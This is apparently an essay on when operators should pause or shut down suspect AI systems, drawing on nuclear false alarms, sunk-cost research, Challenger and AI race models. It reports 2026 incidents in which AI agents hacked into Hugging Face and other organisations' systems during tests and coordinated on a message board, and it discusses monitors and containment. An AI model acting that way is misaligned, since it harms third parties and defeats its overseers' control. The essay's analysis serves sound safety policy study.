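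This argument favours pausing a system over leaving it running, but it does not justify every pause. If the suspected harm is minor and easy to repair, such as a customer-service model giving some customers the wrong opening hours, the operator can correct the mistake without taking the service offline. Reversibility is also little help in deciding how long a stop should last. A half-hour pause and a two-year ban may both leave the model's weights intact, but the ban could do much more damage to people who need the model.

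### When stopping does lasting harm

Sometimes people depend on a system so heavily that even a short shutdown is dangerous. NORAD's warning computer was producing false warnings of attack, but switching it off without a replacement would have left commanders without its analysis if a real attack had come. After the second June alarm, NORAD moved to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Commanders lost some detailed displays but kept the essential information.

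A hospital could face a similar choice. Suppose it uses an AI system to watch patients overnight and recommend drug doses, and staff find signs that an attacker may have altered it. Switching the system off with nobody to take over would cause one death on average, while leaving an altered system running would cause twenty more deaths than stopping it in time. The threshold formula then gives about 5%, so at a 2% probability of danger, a full shutdown would do more expected harm than good. If extra nurses could reduce the expected deaths from a shutdown to 0.1, the threshold would drop to about 0.5%, and the hospital should switch the system off.

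The hospital may also have a better choice than either of these, which is to keep the monitoring but require a doctor to approve every dose. This would remove the most dangerous function while preserving the one patients cannot safely lose.

A power grid is harder because a sudden stop might cause the disaster that the operator fears. Suppose an AI system balances electricity supply and demand, and disconnecting it would certainly black out a city. If the worst the system could do is cause the same blackout, disconnecting it achieves nothing, however likely the danger is. An immediate stop makes sense only if the system might do something worse, such as destroying equipment that would take months to replace. Otherwise the operator should transfer control to people or conventional software one area at a time.

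A developer may also fear that a rival will use the pause to gain a permanent advantage. The developer could restart its model but might not recover its lead. This is a real objection when the lead is small and the winner of the race would gain lasting power. It is much weaker against a pause of a few hours or days, which will rarely decide the race. The developer would need to show that the delay was long enough to change the outcome and that the change would harm people other than its own shareholders.

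In these cases, either choice can do permanent harm, so the operator cannot decide by picking the reversible one. They have to compare how large and how likely each loss is, and look for a smaller step that avoids most of both losses.

### What AI developers can learn from the warning systems

The clearest practical lesson is to compare independent sources of evidence. American commanders used satellites that detected a missile's heat and radars that detected the missile itself, so a cloud that caused a false alarm in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. By contrast, the agreement among Petrov's satellites was weak evidence of an attack if the same sunlight or software could cause false alarms in all of them.

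An AI developer could compare the output of a monitor that reads the model's reasoning with network records and reports from outside companies. Two monitors built from the same model are less useful because they may make the same mistakes. The developer also needs to know where the evidence came from. In June 1980 the false missiles appeared on several screens, but all of them came from NORAD's faulty equipment, so an officer who counted each screen as separate confirmation would have been misled.

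The time available to check a warning depends partly on design. Soviet planners gained time by building forces that could survive an attack. An AI developer can gain time by isolating a model from the internet, limiting the passwords it can use, and making a pause quick and cheap. These measures reduce the harm that can occur during an investigation.

It also helps if the people on duty understand how their instruments fail. Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs. He knew enough to find a perfect reliability score suspicious. Blair, who met Petrov, described him similarly, as someone who had not learned to accept a computer's assessment as final.

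Staff can know an instrument's weaknesses without distrusting every alarm. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff kept a dangerous test running because they had a plausible explanation for the network scan. A useful record would list which faults cause false alarms, what those alarms look like and how staff can quickly check for each fault. By October 1980, NORAD had added a screen showing what it was sending to other centres and had opened a separate site for testing software. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, congressional auditors at GAO said they expected these changes to prevent the same failures from happening again.

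A graded response plan should cover how to de-escalate as well as how to escalate. On June 3, officers kept escalating after NORAD had rejected the warning, partly because nobody had a clear procedure for stopping. An AI developer should likewise decide what evidence would allow a paused system to restart. Otherwise a false alarm may keep the system offline long after the reason for the pause has disappeared.

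Petrov's story is a poor argument for relying on one wise person. Podvig writes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people follow checklists and share the assumptions behind them. AI staff may also have to judge thousands of actions by many agents at once, which is very different from judging five missiles on a screen.

### The alarms that ended well

Historians can study these false alarms partly because none of them started a nuclear war. If one had, few records or historians might have survived. The known cases may therefore make the safeguards look more reliable than they were. General George Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, said the world had avoided nuclear war through skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected that divine intervention had contributed most.

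There were also few serious cases. If each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980 had carried a one-in-four chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about 32% of the time. The real chance was surely much lower, because a launch required many further decisions, but we cannot infer that from the good outcomes alone.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Bennett notes that governments have strong reasons to hide close calls and the procedures around them. Petrov's alarm stayed secret for years, and the public did not learn of the May 1980 alarm until officials declassified Brown's memo. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now public, but the evidence consists mainly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

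The shooting down of the Korean airliner shows that mistaken human judgement could end in disaster, and it should be considered alongside Petrov's alarm, which people remember as evidence that human judgement works. Soviet controllers had been tracking an American spy plane nearby and confused it with the airliner on radar. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which might have suggested a civilian aircraft, but was still ordered to fire. This happened less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, amid the same fear of the United States.

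The nuclear record also contains no real missile attack on either superpower, so it cannot show whether the officers who dismissed false alarms would have recognised a true one. Hart and Goldwater worried about this and asked whether staff could have handled a real attack that began while false data was coming in. An officer who automatically called every alarm false would have been right every time from 1979 to 1983, but the same habit would have failed at OpenAI in 2026.

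## Sunk costs and the pull to carry on

An AI operator has usually spent a great deal on a system by the time it sees a warning sign. The money, time and effort that it cannot recover, whether it stops or continues, are sunk costs. They should not affect the choice, but people often treat them as a reason to continue.

### What counts as sunk

Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on a training run and needs another $200 million to finish it. If the finished model would bring in $500 million, finishing gains $300 million. If it would bring in only $150 million, finishing loses a further $50 million. These amounts would be the same if the developer had spent $10 million or $10 billion so far, because it can't recover that money whether or not it finishes the run.

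Counting money already spent distorts the threshold for stopping. With the $500 million model, a needless cancellation costs the $300 million that finishing would have gained. If missing a danger costs $500 billion, as in the earlier example, cancelling has the lower expected loss once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.06%. A developer that adds the $1 billion already spent to the cost of a needless cancellation gets a threshold of about 0.26%. At a 0.1% probability of danger, it would carry on with an expected loss of $500 million, although cancelling has an expected loss of about $300 million.

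Future costs and benefits do matter, including the price of restarting a paused run and the revenue and research results that a finished model would produce. A contractual cost counts only if it depends on the decision. If the developer must pay rent on its chips until March whatever it does, that rent is effectively sunk even before it is paid. But a penalty for failing to deliver a model to a customer is a real cost of stopping.

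Finishing a nearly complete project may be a sound decision. Northcraft (1986) points out that when most of the cost comes early, a small final expense often yields a large return, even if the project as a whole loses money.

It is easy to count money already spent by mistake. In *The psychology of project termination*, Meyer (2013) asked 482 people involved in project management about a $25 million project that was now expected to cost $33.5 million. It was planned to return 30%, or about $32.5 million in all. Meyer found that 64% chose to continue and attributed this largely to excessive optimism, since the project would lose money. But that loss includes money already spent. In one version, the company had spent $27.5 million, needed another $6 million and could salvage $14 million by stopping. Continuing was better by about $12.5 million, unless the company had an exceptionally profitable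 use for the money elsewhere.

### The founding experiments

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. In the other groups, the division chosen first received between $8 million and $10 million. Staw called this escalating commitment and suggested that people put more money into their own failing choice to justify having made it.

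In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the effect of past spending more directly. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% to finish the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee proposed using the last $1 million of its research funds to build one. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

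Students told of the earlier spending also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41% on average against 34% for those not told. This suggests that sunk costs can bias a person's view of the facts as well as the final choice. An operator that has invested heavily in an AI system might underestimate the probability of danger and so fail to shut the system down, even if its threshold for doing so is correct.

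In the plane experiment, however, the students who had spent more were also closer to finishing, so the result may partly reflect a wish to complete things (Garland and Conlon, 1998). Another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments avoids this problem. A theatre sold season tickets at full price or at a randomly assigned discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 for those with discounts. The difference had disappeared by the second half.

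### What later studies found

The general effect of sunk costs has held up better than Staw's finding about personal responsibility. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results published between 1976 and 2013. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, so a typical person with sunk costs leaned further towards continuing than about two-thirds of people without them. The effect was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment, which is a concern for training runs that last months.

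Most of these studies used imaginary scenarios, and many tested students. Experiments with real stakes have given mixed results. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which most players correctly ignored what they had paid to reach an island. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people who had worked to earn a lottery ticket could swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's tendency to overvalue things they own.

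Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have often failed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, used the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect and observed no escalation. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that 365 Polish speakers gave more money to the more successful division, regardless of who had made the first choice. Their study left out a step in which Staw's students justified that choice in writing, which may have weakened the sense of responsibility. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. The person who started an AI project may therefore not always be the one most reluctant to stop it.

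### The Challenger launch

Past commitments can also make people accept warning signs that once alarmed them. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA that cold rubber might not seal in time. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, the lowest at any previous launch. Gas had leaked past a ring on that flight, but also on one at 75°F, and NASA officials challenged the link with temperature. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat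 and put on his management hat, and the managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections.

Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later testified that they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. Reversing the burden of proof was a serious mistake because waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew. Even weak evidence of danger was enough to justify a delay under the stopping threshold.

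The available evidence was fairly strong, but the engineers had not presented all of it. Their charts showed the flights with damaged rings and left out those without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared both and found heat damage to the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the mistake to 1981, when engineers first found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring. The design was not supposed to allow any erosion, but engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate it, and approved the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process, and each safe return made the new level of damage seem acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On this account,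 people mostly followed the rules while their idea of a normal flight gradually changed, and they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in 1999 that Vaughan had put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Managers had overruled the engineers who knew the joint best. Boisjoly had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a loss of life, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. These people had not come to see the risk as normal. The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different stages, since Vaughan's explains well why engineers kept approving flights for years and Perrow's better explains what happened on the evening before the launch.

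Normalisation is much easier to identify after a disaster than before one. Engineers must sometimes decide that an unexpected result is harmless, and they are often right. It helps to ask whether they understand why it is harmless or know only that it has done no harm so far. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way. This finding supports Vaughan's theory, but it is not an independent test because Vaughan helped to write that part of the investigators' report.

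Poor communication explains OpenAI's response to its agents' message board in 2026 better than normalisation does. The break-in at Hugging Face came only about six weeks after the first signs, and the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about the message board, so they could not have grown used to it.

### When past spending is informative

Some economists think it is often sensible to consider sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that past spending can carry information about a project's prospects, that a reputation for finishing things can be valuable, and that someone who has spent most of a budget may be unable to afford an alternative.

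The argument about reputation has some experimental support. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident if they continued after an earlier investment. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. An AI developer known for abandoning projects might struggle to attract staff, suppliers and customers.

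But a developer also benefits from a reputation for stopping when a system may be dangerous, and people who admire persistence with a failing product may not admire persistence with an unsafe one. Any harm to the developer's reputation from stopping is a future cost, so it counts towards the cost of a needless stop, but its size has no fixed relation to the amount already spent. The effects of a tight budget count in the same way. If the developer could not afford to train another model, cancelling this one would cost more, but a pause that preserved the weights would avoid most of that loss.

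Past spending is most relevant when it provides information. A billion dollars' worth of steady progress is a good reason to expect that the last $200 million will produce a useful model, but a much weaker reason to expect a safe one. Models generally become more capable as training continues, so a dangerous ability may appear only near the end, and months without an incident may be little evidence about the final weeks. Challenger's managers faced a similar problem, because 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely but none had launched in such cold weather. Heavy spending on training may even justify more caution if it has produced a more powerful model.

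The defence therefore explains why a sensible operator might sometimes appear to honour sunk costs, but it does not justify counting past spending as a reason to continue.

### Have sunk costs swayed AI laboratories?

None of these experiments involved decisions at an AI laboratory, and the closest evidence concerns other technology projects. Wang and Keil's *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. AI developers are therefore plausibly vulnerable too, but those experiments asked people to play roles and did not observe companies.

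The cases from 2026 do not settle whether sunk costs delay shutdowns. OpenAI's account suggests that it restarted its tests in July because it believed engineers had fixed the problem, not because of money already spent. Later that month the company halted all use of the research model despite the cost of training it, and it has since refused to resume a model it had stopped. Sunk costs did not prevent those decisions, but they might have delayed earlier ones.

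Anthropic's reluctance to withdraw Fable 5 is equally ambiguous. The company had just paid to develop the model, expected to earn money from it, and believed the alarm was wrong. If commercial motives played a part, expected revenue is a simpler explanation than sunk costs, because it would influence even a perfectly rational company. The two are hard to separate from outside, since the most expensive models are usually also the ones their developers expect to earn the most.

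Better evidence would be internal records in which staff cited past spending as a reason to continue, or a comparison of projects with similar prospects but different amounts already spent. Without such evidence, the influence of sunk costs on AI laboratories is only a reasonable suspicion. An operator can't remove the influence of future revenue, or of pressure from rivals and investors, by reasoning more clearly about the past, so those influences need a different remedy.

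### Reducing the pull

Knowing about sunk costs does not seem to be enough to stop people from being swayed by them. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had studied the idea in an economics course were no less susceptible than others, and Roth and colleagues found no clear benefit from economic training in the research they reviewed.

A common recommendation is to give the decision to someone who did not start the project. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) examined this with 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm. The employees imagined that the firm had spent $60,000 pursuing a sale it would probably lose. They could stop, or risk another $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Some read that they had approved the original spending, and others that a predecessor had. The feedback also varied, praising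 the earlier judgement in some cases and criticising it in others.

| Who approved the original spending | Continued after reassuring feedback | Continued after critical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The same manager | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

New managers were less likely than the original managers to continue, but only when the feedback was reassuring. After critical feedback, the original managers were the most willing to stop. The options were also worded differently in the two feedback conditions, so the criticism may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that an operator should not soften bad news to protect the people in charge of a project.

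A new decision-maker may also share the original team's enthusiasm. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who favoured a project but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. *Vicarious entrapment* cites several studies in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation, but its own experiments suggest that this benefit can disappear when the new decision-maker identifies with the old one. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested a change of responsibility again in 2022, and FORRT's catalogue of replications records the results as mixed in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. An AI developer would therefore gain little by passing the decision to another executive who wants the model released, and would do better to give it to a safety team with no stake in the release.

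Planning when to reconsider may also help. In three experiments, including two based on poker, Doerflinger (2017) found that people were less likely to stick to a failing course if they had planned to think carefully at a critical point. A developer could schedule such a review before each large increase in computing power. It could then ask whether it would pay to finish training the model if it had received the half-trained version for free and knew about the warning signs.

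A stricter approach is to set minimum targets in advance and consider withdrawing if the project misses them. Meyer reports that this worked best of the remedies Simonson and Staw tested in 1992. But the evidence for it is limited, and another remedy from the same study, holding people accountable for how they decide, failed a 2021 replication listed in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*. For a dangerous system, the targets would concern safety rather than profit, and would serve as a simple rule set before any alarm is raised.

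## When rivals will not stop

An operator that ignores its sunk costs may still have reasons to keep a suspect system running, and two of them are easy to confuse. One is that the operator bears the whole cost of stopping but only part of the cost of a disaster, which would be true even if it had no competitors. The other is that it may fear competitors will overtake it during a pause, and it could have this fear even if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

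### What the company itself can lose

In the worked example, a needless stop costs $0.5 billion and a miss costs $500 billion, so stopping is the right choice when the probability of danger is above 0.1%. If the company running the system is worth $20 billion, victims of a disaster could sue it into bankruptcy but could not take more than it has. A miss therefore costs its owners at most $20 billion, and their threshold is 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2.4%.

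If an alarm means there is a 0.9% chance of danger, that chance lies between the two thresholds. Stopping is still clearly better for society, but continuing costs the owners only about $180 million on average. Even owners who judge the danger correctly are therefore about $320 million better off if they ignore the alarm.

The owners also lose any customers who move to a rival. If those customers are worth another $1 billion to the company, its threshold rises to about 7%. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* adds that shareholders, staff and customers know what they would lose in a shutdown, while the benefit, a lower chance of some unknown disaster, is shared by everyone on Earth.

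Companies sometimes accept costs that this calculation would not justify. Their leaders would suffer in the disaster too, and they care about their reputations. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers, although it does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

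Legal liability narrows the gap by making the company pay for the harm it causes. In the example, the owners would stop at a 0.9% chance of danger only if they stood to lose about $56 billion. A company worth $20 billion cannot lose that much, but the largest developers can. Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* For a company of that size, full liability for a $500 billion disaster would bring the private threshold back to 0.1%.

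Full liability is unlikely because victims may struggle to prove which system harmed them or that its developer was at fault. If they recovered only a tenth of their losses, the threshold would be about 1%, and the company would again ignore the alarm. Liability also fails if a disaster is too large for any company to pay for or leaves no working courts.

Compulsory insurance would provide money beyond what the company owns. On its own, it could make the company less careful, because the insurer would pay for the harm. A premium that rises with the risk would help, as would a policy that requires the company to stop after a serious alarm. Insurers would find such policies hard to price without a history of similar disasters, and their funds are limited. The US nuclear industry partly solves this with a shared pool. If an accident costs more than the plant's policy covers, every reactor operator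 must contribute, up to a legal cap. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial interest in how its rivals respond to alarms.

A regulator could instead fine companies for ignoring alarms, whether or not any harm followed. In the example, a fine of slightly more than $320 million would be enough to make the owners stop if it were certain to be imposed, although the possible disaster is more than a thousand times as costly. But a company could avoid the fine by not running a monitor, so the law would have to require monitoring as well.

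### A model of the race

None of these measures removes the fear of losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how that fear affects safety.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

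Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

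s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They take more when µ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but a close rival forces it to cut its precautions. The leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At this level of safety, the second team gains nothing by taking more risk to get ahead.

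The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader takes risks when it knows a rival is close. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

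The model leaves out much of what matters in a decision to stop. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team sees a warning sign and has to decide whether to pause. Teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, but a real system can do harm before anyone has won, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities. Sharing evidence of danger could have the opposite effect, by showing rivals that they are at risk too. The model shows how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, but its percentages are not forecasts.

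### The argument for carrying on

A developer might admit that its system could be dangerous and still argue that stopping would make the world less safe. Anthropic made a cautious version of this argument in June 2026, in an essay about AI systems that build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's warning that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more bluntly in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

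Spelled out in full, the reasoning is:

1. A less careful rival is close enough to take the lead during the pause.
2. That rival would carry on even if it saw the same danger.
3. The pause would not persuade the rival to pause, or a government to make it do so.
4. Whoever leads will largely determine how safe AI is, and the operator could not regain the lead.
5. The extra danger from the rival's lead is greater than the danger of letting the suspect system run.

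If all five claims are true, even an operator that cares only about public safety should carry on. The threshold formula can include this argument by counting the danger from the rival as part of the cost of a needless stop. To justify ignoring an alarm that means a 0.9% chance of danger, that cost would have to rise from $0.5 billion to more than $4.5 billion. Suppose a rival in the lead would add one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion disaster, an expected harm of $5 billion. Carrying on would then be justified only if a pause had more than an 80% chance of giving the rival the lead. If the rival would add ten percentage points, that threshold would fall to 8%. The argument therefore works only if the rival is much more dangerous or a pause is likely to give it the lead.

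How likely a rival is to overtake during a pause depends on which rival the operator has in mind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the field and that China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot had been closing the gap, often at a fraction of the cost. A two-week pause would use up little of a lead of several months. It could easily let OpenAI or Anthropic overtake the other, but an operator that refused to pause for that reason would have to show that the other company is much less careful. Felstead points out that every laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and they cannot all be right.

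A careful developer in the lead may also differ less from a careless one than the argument requires. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A developer that ignores a serious alarm gives up some of the caution that was supposed to make its lead valuable.

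AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that rely on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). They could use a pause to catch up but would find it harder to move ahead. The argument is weaker for a rival that does most of its own research.

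When one company discloses a danger, its rivals may discover the same danger in their own systems. Less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic might never have noticed these incidents without OpenAI's announcement.

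The New Indian Express describes a newer race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect greater harm to itself from a catastrophe, and restricting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If that is right, an operator that pauses should publish its reasons so that rivals can judge whether they face the same danger. The evidence may not persuade everyone. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

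The length of the pause matters as much as the length of the lead. A developer can investigate an alarm in hours and repair a faulty test environment in days or weeks. A year-long pause could change who leads, so it needs much stronger evidence or an agreement with rivals. Ten pauses of two weeks would also add up to a delay of almost five months.

AI Futures Project argues that time gained late in the development of AI is worth more than time gained early, because more capable models can help with safety research. This is a good reason for a developer not to use up its lead on a long pause before there is any sign of danger. It does not justify ignoring an alarm, since a lead improves safety only if the developer is willing to use it to slow down at some point. In an example with invented numbers, the group puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if American companies proceed at full speed,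 and at 40% if they slow down as much as they can while staying ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about these figures, but the example shows that someone who worries about losing to China can still support a substantial slowdown.

### What the companies did in 2026

In the July 28 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked the US government to help build the ability to slow AI development later, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

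OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the open letter from frontier lab employees, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An early count found 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the three workforces. Many were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter is good evidence that people who make these decisions feel competitive pressure, but signing it did not commit any company to slow down.

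The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the laboratories' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Both players would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. On this view, no laboratory could slow down alone without losing out to its rivals.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a two-week training pause, prompted by the Hugging Face break-in and by signs that its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had said in a report that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI's decision suggests that the prisoner's dilemma describes a short pause poorly. Continuing to train can also hurt a company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without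 the pause.

OpenAI did not visibly fall behind in the following weeks. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major step towards AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Anthropic's commercial position is harder to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in mid-September that the company was winning the race, citing two consecutive profitable quarters, but that lead may have had nothing to do with the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. But OpenAI's finance chief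 had already told staff in August that a listing could come as early as 2027, so the pause may not have delayed it.

This is only one case, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have done without the pause. Altman said the pause would affect later releases, so some of the harm to OpenAI may not have been visible by September. The case is still the best available evidence on the question, and it does not support the fear that a leading developer will lose its place by stopping for two weeks.

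Anthropic did not pause training as OpenAI had, but Gizmodo reports that the company halted outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, and briefly halted its own, while it repaired weaknesses in the test environments. This removed an immediate danger at little commercial cost. But the company learned less about what its new models could do while the testing was halted, a drawback that a pause in training would not have had.

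In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September 12 essay that the heads of rival companies endorsed, Amodei wrote that he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

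The only measure Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own was giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same that day. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* describes the plan's checkpoints. For example, the developer of a model that could escape ordinary containment would need certification before going further. These limits would depend on other companies and government support. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that Amodei also accepts that the lead over China restricts how far democracies can slow down. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

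Critics suspected a commercial motive. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya as saying that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that expensive rules would protect established companies from newcomers. The critics have a point, because a limit on the pace of development tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and Anthropic was one of them. But a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still reduce the danger. A better test of sincerity is whether Anthropic would accept a limit that made it give up its lead, and by September no such limit existed.

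The companies quickly copied measures that required little of them, such as admitting evaluators, but were slow to copy more demanding ones. An operator that stops for a few days to deal with a specific danger therefore has some hope that others will follow, but it should not expect them to match a year-long stop.

### The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman

Even if a company's directors conclude they should stop, staff and investors may not let them. The best-known test came in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board existed partly to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, and nobody disputed that it had the legal power to dismiss him. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors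 who had removed him left the board.

Money was probably part of the reason. Second Thoughts notes that senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and stood to lose payouts of millions of dollars if Altman left. Shutting down an important model could threaten the same employees' payouts. It would also anger customers who had no stake in who ran the company.

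There are several reasons not to read too much into the episode:

- The board was not trying to stop an AI system. Second Thoughts quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded from interviews with both sides that the dispute was about whether the board could control Altman, and not about safety.
- The directors acted quickly and in secret, and never gave staff a convincing explanation. Employees might have reacted differently to evidence that a model was breaking into other companies' computers.
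- Removing a popular leader threatens everyone's future at the company. A two-week pause in training does not.

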